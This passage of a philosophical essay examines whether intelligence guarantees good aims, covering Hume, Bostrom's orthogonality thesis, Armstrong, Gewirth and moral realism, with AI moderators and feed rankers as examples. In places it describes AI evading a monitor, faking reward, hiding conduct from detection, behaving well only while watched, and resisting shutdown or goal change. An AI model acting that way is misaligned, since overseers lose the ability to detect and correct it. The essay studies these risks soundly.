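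Reason can still change what people do. Hume thought we could call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if the person chooses means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But if his beliefs are true and his means are effective, Hume would not call his desire unreasonable, however odd it is. Hume's notorious example is that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

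Hume's later work *Concerning Moral Sentiment* adds an argument about where explanations stop. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no answer. Hume concluded that people must want some things for their own sake, and that feeling determines what those things are. The first conclusion is hard to deny, but the second doesn't follow from it. The chain of reasons might end in a truth about what is worth wanting, and some philosophers think that reason can discover such truths.

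Hume illustrated the difference between ignorance and bad aims with two killers. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, and more information would have stopped him. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother and had her killed anyway. An AI moderator could fail in either way. Greater intelligence would help if it marked the report about the damaged Kyiv monastery as false because it had missed the evidence, but if its goal were to protect Russia's reputation, greater intelligence would make it better at hiding the damage.

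Reason still matters to morality. Hume thought that working out which laws and practices serve society often takes very accurate reasoning, and that people prefer the useful ones because they care about human happiness. On his account, intelligence contributes a good deal to judgement but does not supply the aims.

He also thought people believe otherwise because some desires, including benevolence, are so calm that we mistake them for reasoning. When someone decides to help a stranger without any visible emotion, it looks as if intellect alone made the choice. People can make a similar mistake about chatbots. A patient, even-tempered answer can look like a natural result of intelligence, even though developers trained the model to answer that way.

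### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom extended this line of thought to machines. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go together "with more or less any final goal". He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", meaning at right angles, like the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. His examples of possible final goals for an AI include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

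"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to the system's decisions to count as its goal, and that takes some processing power. An agent that could modify itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" leaves open how hard a combination would be to build.

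The thesis concerns intelligence in the narrow sense. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post, gives the example of someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, while an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and their actions fit them. Bostrom's view is closer to the economist's, though he also requires skill at getting results.

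Bostrom makes the same point with Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom does not dispute that. But the man could still be excellent at planning, and would presumably schedule painful procedures such as dental work for Tuesdays.

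Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, because it implies that no belief can give an agent a new goal by itself. Many philosophers reject that theory, however, so Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, do motivate anyone who holds them. Bostrom describes three ways in which a highly intelligent agent could still have a cruel goal:

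1. It might have other desires strong enough to override the belief.
2. It might never acquire the belief, because intelligence does not require it or because the agent lacks some other faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.
3. Its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* argues that these replies vary in strength. A committed moral realist will reply to the first that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to win. The third is hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as working like a belief. The second is the most promising, since an agent can be good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about everything.

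The argument also applies to an AI moderator. Its job would require it to know a great deal about morality, but only in the sense of predicting what people will find cruel or unfair, and it can do that without believing that anything is wrong. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), goes further and allows that an AI might answer moral questions better than anyone else, yet could still have no motive to act on its answers.

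### Two rankers with the same forecasts

The usual mathematical picture of a rational agent keeps goals and knowledge apart. The agent chooses the act $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

For each act $a$, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome $o$ given that act, $P(o \mid a)$, by the outcome's value, $U(o)$, and adds up the results. This fits AI researcher Stuart Russell's definition, quoted in Quanta Magazine, that an entity is intelligent if it chooses actions it can expect to achieve its objectives. A more intelligent agent will have more accurate probabilities and consider more acts. But the procedure doesn't choose $U$, so someone or something has to supply it from outside.

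Suppose a social network has to choose which of two posts to put at the top of people's feeds. It has two ranking programs, which make identical forecasts but score posts differently.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading time | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Predicted chance of angering the reader | 60% | 10% |
| Ranker 1: minutes | 8 | 5 |
| Ranker 2: minutes − 10 × chance of anger | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

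Ranker 1 picks post A and ranker 2 picks post B. The 10 in the second formula means that angering one reader is as bad as losing ten minutes of reading. With a weight of 6, the posts would tie at 4.4, and with any lower weight ranker 2 would pick post A too. So the choice depends on how many minutes of reading would make up for angering one reader, which is a value judgement rather than a prediction.

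Better forecasts can change a ranker's choice. If new data showed that post A would anger only 20% of readers, ranker 2 would score it at 6 and switch to it. But better forecasts need not make the two rankers agree. Suppose both could foresee exactly which readers each post would anger, and that anger had no effect on reading time. Ranker 1 would still show everyone post A. Ranker 2 would show post B to everyone whom A would anger and B would not. On the original figures, the rankers would therefore choose different posts for between 50% and 60% of readers, depending on how many people both posts would anger, even though they agreed on every fact about those readers.

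X's "For You" feed works in much the same way. X says that a model based on Grok predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and that the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. According to documentation of the code on Mintlify, a predicted share or follow raises the score, while a predicted block, mute or report of the author lowers it. The model supplies the probabilities, but the weights reflect what the company wants from the feed. Even if X tunes the weights automatically, someone has to choose what to tune them for.

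The company has apparently changed its mind about one of them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's earlier formula seemed to ignore whether a user would pause on a post. The article presents this as a good choice, because people pause on trashy posts they would never share. The code on Mintlify does count pausing. A feed that promotes posts people pause on is not necessarily more or less intelligent than one that doesn't, but it has a different goal.

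Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. This is a mistake if the feed's goal is to show people what they want to see. If the goal is to get a response, outrage counts as success, and a better predictor would find more of it.

The formula illustrates Bostrom's thesis but does not prove it. As *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out, classical decision theory assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. But Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), argues that agents do not tend to split into one part that holds values and another that holds beliefs. Ranker 2's beliefs and values might also be hard to separate. As its model of people improved, it might start to distinguish rage at an insult from indignation at a real injustice. Its goal was to avoid "anger", so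 the distinction would force some change in the goal, but it would not by itself settle whether indignation should still count against a post.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tried to defend the thesis without assuming that every agent works like the formula. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming less efficient. Others are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. Apart from these exceptions, he argues, highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal.

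His argument starts with agents that nobody could build. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, rules out those that don't fit its observations, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then works out which actions would bring the most reward on average across those programs. No computer could finish this calculation. The reward is a number that AIXI receives, so one could reward it for curing diseases or for spreading rumours without changing the rest of the method.

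AIXI's design does limit its goals, however. Yudkowsky notes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a version of AIXI with limited computing time can have goals only about its own inputs, such as the reward signal. If it were rewarded for making diamonds, its goal would be the rewards, and faking them would serve that goal just as well. This limit does not refute the thesis, which requires only that, for each goal, at least one possible design can pursue it intelligently.

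To extend the argument from AIXI to machines that could exist, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like being to design a smaller AI that pursues a given goal in our world. If it could succeed, then such an AI is possible. Someone who denies this has to say that no designer could build one, not even a society with a million years and vast resources, and that a rich and determined human society could not pursue the goal effectively. The last claim is the hardest to accept for many bad goals, because history has plenty of examples of people pursuing them effectively. Armstrong's list of gifted scientists who did evil includes Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme before and during the Second World War.

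Armstrong next considers AI at about the human level. People have wanted an enormous range of things, and he thinks that if we can build such an AI at all, we could give it any goal that a person has ever had. Threats widen the range further, because someone with a gun to their head will work ingeniously at whatever the gunman orders, and the threat does not change how intelligent they are. Armstrong suggests reproducing this arrangement in one program, with a capable part whose only goal is to survive and a simple monitor that punishes it for failing to advance the chosen goal. This design seems fragile, since the capable part would have a strong incentive to disable the monitor.

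Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a system might be unable to give it certain goals. Some people expect all superhuman AIs to converge on a few goals, usually moral ones. If they are right, designers who wanted a different goal would fail even if they foresaw the convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

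He then imagines an Oracle, a superhuman AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Anyone could connect it to a less intelligent AI with a bad goal, which would ask it what each possible action would lead to and choose the most effective one. The combined system would be superhumanly good at pursuing the bad goal. A platform owner could misuse an honest fact-checker in the same way, by asking it which damaging stories about a political ally are true and then burying those. A benevolent Oracle might refuse to answer, but accuracy alone would not make it refuse. Even if the Oracle itself has no bad goal, the combined system does, and that system affects the people whose posts disappear.

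Armstrong concludes that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of machines we could build, but he does not claim to have proved the thesis for them. Dung finds some support for this conclusion in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Video-game AIs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether every such reward could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. The best way to challenge the thesis is probably to argue that some abilities can be learned only by systems with certain goals, since intelligence would then limit goals after all.

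### What the thesis leaves open

The word "orthogonal" has caused some confusion, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll asking readers what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that people's understanding of the thesis depends on how the question is worded.

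Intelligence and good aims could be closely correlated in the systems that people build, even if every other combination is possible. Almost all developers want an AI that people can live with, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that such an AI may be about as easy to build as any other kind. It may also be hard to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Bostrom expects a less comforting relationship, because he thinks that an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human values.

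The thesis also does not show that bad goals are likely. An AI with a goal picked at random would probably be bad for us, because most conceivable goals have nothing to do with human welfare, but developers do not pick goals at random. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) draws a more careful conclusion from the thesis and the separate claim that power would be useful for most final goals. He thinks that together they suggest we should not be extremely confident, before we release a very capable agent, that it won't seek power.

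Finally, an agent may change the goal it starts with, but it usually won't if, as Häggström argued, it judges a new goal by the ones it already has. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. An AI that wanted paperclips would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

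Bostrom lists exceptions, however. An agent might want to become compassionate, or might simplify its goals to save storage. It might also change its goals to win other agents' trust. Suppose that news publishers could inspect a ranker's goals and would deal only with one that valued fairness for its own sake. A ranker whose only goal was to increase reading time might then achieve the most by rewriting itself to value fairness instead. Whether such pressure leads to good aims depends on who is inspecting, since a government censor could use it to produce a ranker that valued obedience.

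Because of such cases, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment, while the weak version holds only that each combination can exist in some environment. An agent that has to change its goal to survive among its neighbours is a counterexample only to the strong version. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a related objection to the paperclip example. It accepts that the example shows that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but argues that the example also tacitly assumes that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection.

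### Why a possibility is enough

Although the thesis leaves much open, it is enough to defeat "it is smart, therefore it is good", because a single possible counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good aims. Similarly, one expensive lock that a burglar could open shows that price does not guarantee security, though a buyer might still treat a high price as a good sign.

The two rankers show why skill can be weak evidence of a system's goal. Suppose you think a platform is equally likely to have installed ranker 1 or ranker 2, and you then see it make perfect forecasts for a month. You should still think the two equally likely, because both make the same forecasts. The forecasts would be evidence about the goal only if, say, companies with better forecasters also tended to choose kinder formulas. That may be true, but we would have to find out by studying companies rather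 than intelligence in the abstract.

The same reasoning defeats the argument that an AI must be dangerous because it is smart. Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about AI, concludes from the thesis that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also that an attempt could fail, and that the AI would not then decide to be nice of its own accord.

Someone could still insist that a system with terrible goals is not truly intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that refusing to call a powerful system intelligent would not make it less powerful. That definition would also mean that nobody could call an AI moderator intelligent without first showing that its goals were good.

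## The argument that reason leads to morality

Bostrom's thesis would be false if every agent that became clever enough also became good. Philosophers have argued for something like this since ancient Greece. The best version of their case has three premises:

1. *Truth*: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. *Discovery*: a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which ones.
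3. *Motivation*: an agent that knows what is right is moved to do it.

If all three are true, a superhuman AI moderator would know that burying true reports to please its owner is wrong, and would be reluctant to do it. Häggström, who defends Bostrom's thesis, accepts that the three together would defeat most of his argument. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that good and evil really exist and that anything clever enough is guaranteed to work for the good.

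Specialists are divided about the argument's premises. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view behind the truth premise. Only 41% favoured motivational internalism, the view behind the motivation premise, while 45% were against it. So at most about four in ten can hold both views. The real share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

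### Where the premises come from

Socrates held a very strong form of the motivation premise. In Plato's *Protagoras* he argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. On his account, people who choose a small pleasure now over a larger good later have misjudged the sizes, much as we misjudge the size of distant objects, and would have chosen the larger good if they had measured correctly. But this explains only why people harm themselves. To explain why they harm others, Socrates also relies on his belief that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it. For his argument to apply to an AI moderator, slanting the news would have to damage the moderator itself, and it is hard to say what that damage would be.

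Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being because it comes from reason itself. His test for a principle is whether you could want everyone to act on it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, since nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. The test doesn't depend on human biology, so it would apply to a rational machine too. Müller and Cannon read Kant as holding that more rational beings see more clearly what is moral and are more strongly moved to do it.

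However, Kant did not mean that clever people are good. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens by warning that intelligence can do great harm without a good will, and he thought that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. His work therefore does not readily support the expectation that a model will be moral because it scores well on tests.

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths, and many of them argue that better moral thinkers should discover more of these truths, just as better mathematicians find more theorems. The analogy is imperfect because moral thinkers have no agreed way to check a claim, as mathematicians do for proofs. Dung discusses a more empirical reason for optimism from Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive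 deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it may be hard to build a highly intelligent system that lacks moral understanding, though he does not say it is impossible.

Thomas Nagel tried to explain how understanding could move someone to act. You go to the dentist today, before anything hurts, to prevent a toothache next month because you recognise that the future pain will be as real as pain felt today. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that recognising other people as equally real gives you a reason to help them in the same way, even if you have no separate desire for their welfare. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), likewise held that a moral belief can move someone by itself, though he allowed that exhaustion or depression may prevent this.

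Exceptions like these matter because a motive can be genuine and still too weak. Ranker 2's aversion to anger, for example, would be too weak at any weight below 6. The three premises lead to good conduct only if the moral motive outweighs any motives that conflict with it.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality without assuming any moral truths at the start. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he assumed only that you act for purposes, and argued that you would contradict yourself if you denied other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. His argument runs roughly as follows:

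1. I act for some purpose of my own.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
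7. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

A burglar who wants to steal some jewels can't do so if he is in prison or too ill to climb through a window. He can therefore accept the first four lines without much trouble.

Line 5 is harder to justify, because needing something is different from having a right to it. The burglar may try his hardest to avoid the police without thinking they would wrong him by catching him. Gewirth would answer that the burglar can't accept that others may take away what he needs for everything he does. But the burglar could refuse to think in terms of what people may or ought to do. He would then simply prefer to stay free, and expect the police to prefer otherwise.

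Philosophers have argued most about the move from "I must claim this" to "others have it too". Gewirth reasons that if being an agent is enough to give me the right, it is enough to give you the right. That would be correct if the burglar claimed the right because he is an agent. But he reached line 5 because *his* plans need *his* freedom. If we generalise from that, we get only that every agent must claim a right to its own freedom. In chess, each player has a reason to protect their own king and can see that the opponent has the same kind of reason, but neither has a reason to protect the other's king.

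Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They proved that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises and a few that he left unstated, without any universal moral principle for the move from "I" to everyone. One of the added premises is that if something ought to happen, it ought also to be possible. Another, in slightly simplified notation, is

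$$\Diamond\varphi \rightarrow O(\varphi \mid \Box\,\mathrm{Good}(a,\varphi))$$

This means that if a state of affairs $\varphi$ is possible and is necessarily good from agent $a$'s point of view, then it ought to come about. The symbol $\mathrm{Good}$ includes the agent, since things are good for someone in particular, but the symbol $O$, for "ought", does not. So the premise moves from "good for the burglar" to "ought to be", which no longer mentions the burglar. Anyone who thinks that the burglar's needs give reasons only to the burglar will reject this premise. The proof is valid and shows more exactly what a doubter has to deny, but it does not settle the old dispute.

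Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using such a proof to protect people from AI. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals and however clever it is, and Kornai hoped that Gewirth's principle could limit rational machines just as firmly. E. J. Bond, a critic of Gewirth, had complained that the argument treats wickedness as "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomed this description, because more competent AIs would then restrain less competent ones.

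The comparison with geometry fails, though, because an agent can contradict itself and carry on, while squaring the circle is impossible. Kornai concedes that people contradict themselves all the time and that it hurts them very little. He also cites Robert Nozick's point that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational. Even a perfectly consistent AI would respect our rights only if it recognised humans as agents with purposes. Kornai notes that people have often denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman, and an AI far more intelligent than us might see us much as we see goldfish.

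Waser, in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, suggests that designers give a machine moral emotions that it could no more modify than people can modify theirs. This safeguard does not depend on a proof and may be a good idea, but it relies on the designers, rather than the machine's intelligence, to make the machine good.

### The person who knows and does not care

A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give her friends sound moral advice, but feel no inclination to follow it herself. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. If amoralists are possible, knowing what is right doesn't always move people to do it, and the motivation premise is false. Dung suggests that some psychopaths may be real examples.

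An internalist can reply that the professor does not really judge anything to be wrong, and that when she calls an act wrong, she means only that other people call it wrong. Similarly, an atheist can become an expert on which foods are kosher without thinking that she should avoid the rest.

Dung accepts this for the sake of argument but shows that it helps little. If internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, we can't use it to predict what a clever system will do. Suppose a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone. The internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

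The reply also weakens the case for the discovery premise. If knowing what is right means being able to give the right answers, a highly intelligent system may well acquire this knowledge, but the example of the professor shows that the system might not act on it. If it means making sincere judgements, which by definition include being moved to act on them, then the motivation premise holds. But we no longer have a reason to expect intelligence to bring such knowledge, because the professor can have any level of intelligence and still lack it. The argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "know", but each is plausible in a different sense.

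Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. This allows for a depressed person who sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. But an AI need not be psychologically normal. And if being practically rational includes caring about the right things, an AI could be skilled at finding means to a goal without being practically rational.

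Nagel could give a better reply, which is that the professor has failed to understand something. She knows the sentence "other people feel pain", but she has not taken in that their pain is as real as hers. If she had, she would be moved, so her indifference would reflect a real gap in her knowledge. But a skilled torturer seems to have no such gap. He knows that his victim's pain is real, and that is why he causes it. Nagel could answer that the torturer still doesn't see the victim's pain as mattering equally. But seeing it that way sounds very close to caring about it, so we would again need a reason to think that intelligence leads people to see it that way.

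### Questioning everything except the goal

Müller and Cannon put the burden of proof on those who argue that AI is a risk. They charge that these arguments switch between two senses of "intelligence", and the charge rests on the idea that a machine has to reason beyond its task to be dangerous. A chess program that evaluates only moves on the board threatens nobody, but it becomes dangerous when it starts to reason about its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology.

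Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. It might realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. If a machine can think about everything else, it seems arbitrary to assume that it can't think about its goals in this way.

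Häggström replies that the machine could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad and reject it. A superintelligence could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would conclude that it isn't. A program that measures value only in Go victories would judge that killing everyone isn't bad, as long as doing so didn't reduce its victories. We could explain that by "bad" we mean causing suffering, or breaking the Ten Commandments. The program might then agree that killing everyone is bad in that sense, but see no reason to care.

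This explains the limit on the machine's thinking. The program thinks about bribes and power supplies because they affect whether it wins. It can also think about its goal, but it can judge that goal only by the goal itself. Dung answers the comparison with people by suggesting that an AI's final goal may be less like our choice of career than like our drives to breathe and eat, which we don't revise on reflection.

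But Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a fixed and narrow final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. If the three premises were true, the Go program would eventually give up its goal. His fallback is that we can't be certain they are true, so some risk remains. That seems right, and anyone deciding whether to trust an AI moderator needs no stronger argument. Müller and Cannon have found a gap in an argument that AI is dangerous, but they haven't shown that AI is safe. They accept that even AI with only narrow intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

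Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that highly intelligent agents may tend to settle on one of several goals, rather than all adopting a single moral goal or keeping the goals they started with. Developers would then have to find out which starting points lead to good goals.

### Making sense of a vague goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a more ambitious attempt to derive ethics from intelligence. He first observes that nobody can write down a goal of any complexity in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, or if there is no paper left to clip. An AI moderator told to remove harmful falsehoods would likewise have to decide whether to remove satire, or rumours that might turn out to be true. The machine therefore has to learn what its goal is.

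This creates a puzzle, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. To learn a goal, the machine needs a standard for telling better versions from worse ones, but then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Without a standard, it is just changing its goal at random.

Petersen answers that the standard is coherence, meaning that the machine's goals and beliefs should fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to reason this way. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, or that he has acquired a better final goal. Petersen doubts there is a sharp line between the two.

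Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, does not mind pain on future Tuesdays. To save money on anaesthetic, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks that someone whose present and future selves work against each other like this is barely a single agent.

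Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. Petersen therefore thinks that an AI that wants later versions to carry on its goals should also see itself as carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers. A paperclip-making AI would work out that its designers wanted useful paperclips and did not want to be turned into paperclips. Even if its designer was a maniac, the designer's goals grew out of other people's, so the AI would end up trying to make sense of everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

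The early steps are more convincing than the later ones. Developers do give AI systems vague instructions, which the systems have to interpret. But an agent cares about its successors because they will advance its goals, and that gives it no reason to advance its predecessors' goals. A woman who has built up a business may want her children to continue it without wanting to continue her father's. Even if the AI did defer to its predecessors, an AI moderator unsure what counts as harmful would presumably defer first to the company that built it, which may not be impartial.

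Coherence also does not determine whose goals to include. The AI could produce a coherent set by ignoring most people's goals. Allan Gibbard made a related objection to Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant who thinks that a consistent agent must be moral. He pointed out that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Petersen grants that this is a problem for Korsgaard, and adds his claims about selves and successors to avoid it.

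He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and notes that several plausible claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. His case has about six steps, and if each were 82% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them held would be 30%. He also accepts that the argument may not apply to an AI with a simple goal that needs no interpretation, such as making as many paperclips as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

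### Kindness without anyone watching

An agent might still behave well for other reasons. Fox and Shulman considered three, each of which requires different conditions: kindness that serves the agent's own goals, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing people for their own sake.

Kindness pays only while others can punish or reward the agent. Take punishment alone. If $g$ is what the agent gains by cheating, $p$ is the chance of being caught and $L$ is the loss if that happens, then honesty pays when

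$$pL > g$$

If the Brazilian court had a 20% chance ($p$) of detecting unequal treatment on a given day, the expected cost of its 500,000-real daily fine ($L$) was 100,000 reais, so cheating would have been profitable if it was worth more than that. A more intelligent agent will better understand the value of a good reputation. But it will also be better at hiding what it does, which lowers $p$, and if it becomes powerful enough to ignore the court, $L$ falls to zero. This incentive to behave well is therefore weakest for the most powerful agents.

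Fox gave the example of how people treat horses, which can't monitor or punish us. Lincoln Cannon objected that the animal rights movement has grown anyway. It has, but its campaigners mostly act for the animals' sake and have little to gain from them. The movement is therefore evidence that powerful beings can care about weaker ones, but it doesn't show that they benefit from doing so.

A lasting disposition could remain even after everyone else had lost their power. A ranker that had rewritten itself to value fairness, as in the earlier example with publishers, would have the usual reason to resist later changes to its goals, and in this case its resistance would protect us.

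But this argument works only if others can tell a real disposition from an imitation when the agent adopts it. "Be fair" and "be fair as long as anyone can punish me" produce the same behaviour under inspection, and an agent choosing purely for gain would prefer the second if it could get away with it. An agent that expected no one to be able to punish it next year would have little reason to commit itself to fairness now.

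An agent that is benevolent in the full sense values people for their own sake. It doesn't need anyone to watch it, and its benevolence would last even if humans had nothing left to offer it or threaten it with. If the three premises were true, intelligence might produce this benevolence. Otherwise it has to come from somewhere else, such as training. Lincoln Cannon thinks it might also emerge on its own, since natural minds and even existing programs have competing goals and shift between them. They do shift, but they could just as easily shift away from benevolence. Cannon agrees with Fox that developers should build benevolence in and not count on its appearing.

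### If the machine found the moral truth

Even if all three premises are true, and a superintelligent AI discovers what morality requires and does it, people might be horrified by the result. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the AI would have a strong moral reason to rearrange all available matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

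Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, doubts that a mind with a godlike ability to take others' perspectives would especially favour humans, any more than it would favour "Aryans". He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to exist in our present form.

People can act on such theories too. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. If so, a company could build an AI with the aims its staff thought best and still endanger everyone else.

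A utilitarian can answer that the theory implies caution. Nobody knows whether AIs feel anything, and if they don't, a universe full of them would contain no happiness. Extinction is also irreversible, so it would be better to keep humanity alive and find out first. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to take that risk now, but a weaker one to a superintelligence that already knows whether AIs have feelings. If other minds would be much happier in our place, a strict utilitarian then has to say that our objection to being replaced is only favouritism towards our own kind.

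Häggström quotes a compromise suggested by Bostrom, in which humans and other animals would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so the utilitarian would give up only about one part in a hundred billion. Someone who thought utilitarianism might be mistaken could gladly accept this, but a strict and certain utilitarian could not, because a galaxy's worth of lost pleasure is still an enormous loss.

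An AI moderator would face smaller versions of the same conflict. Suppose a true report of a rare vaccine side effect would frighten enough people away from the vaccine to increase deaths. A utilitarian moderator might suppress the report, but many readers would think they had a right to see it.

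## The difference between intelligence and good judgement

An AI moderator could do a lot of harm even if its developers succeeded in giving it good aims, such as keeping the public record accurate and fair and caring about the people who read and write the posts. A woman in Sydney was told that her true report about the Kyiv monastery was false, which could happen without anyone wishing Ukrainians ill. An optimist may reply that a sufficiently intelligent system wouldn't make such mistakes, because it could work out what to do about a post just as it works out everything else.

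### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle distinguished two abilities that are conflated in this reply. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but otherwise it is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness, the right goal, and the ability to see which features of a situation matter. Intelligence in the narrow sense is close to Aristotle's cleverness.

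Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because vice distorts our view of what is worth aiming at. But he thought good dispositions also needed understanding, and he compared someone who has only the dispositions to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly. This is a reason to worry about well-meaning moderators that lack understanding, because power over millions of posts would make their mistakes more harmful.

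He also thought that general knowledge is not much use by itself. Someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome probably will. Similarly, a moderator could know all the research on threats and still miss that "see you at the office on Monday" is a threat when a man writes it to the boss who has just fired him.

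Aristotle thought that young people could be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because mathematics deals with abstractions, while practical wisdom needs experience of particular cases. It is hard to say how this applies to a large language model, whose training text describes more divorces, strikes and funerals than anyone could live through. But it usually lacks experience of how its own decisions turn out. If it wrongly removes a baker's post and she loses customers, it may never get that information, though the same is true of many human moderators.

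### Parts that can be tested

"Good judgement" is too broad to test all at once, but some of its parts can be tested separately.

| Part of judgement | What a good moderator does | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
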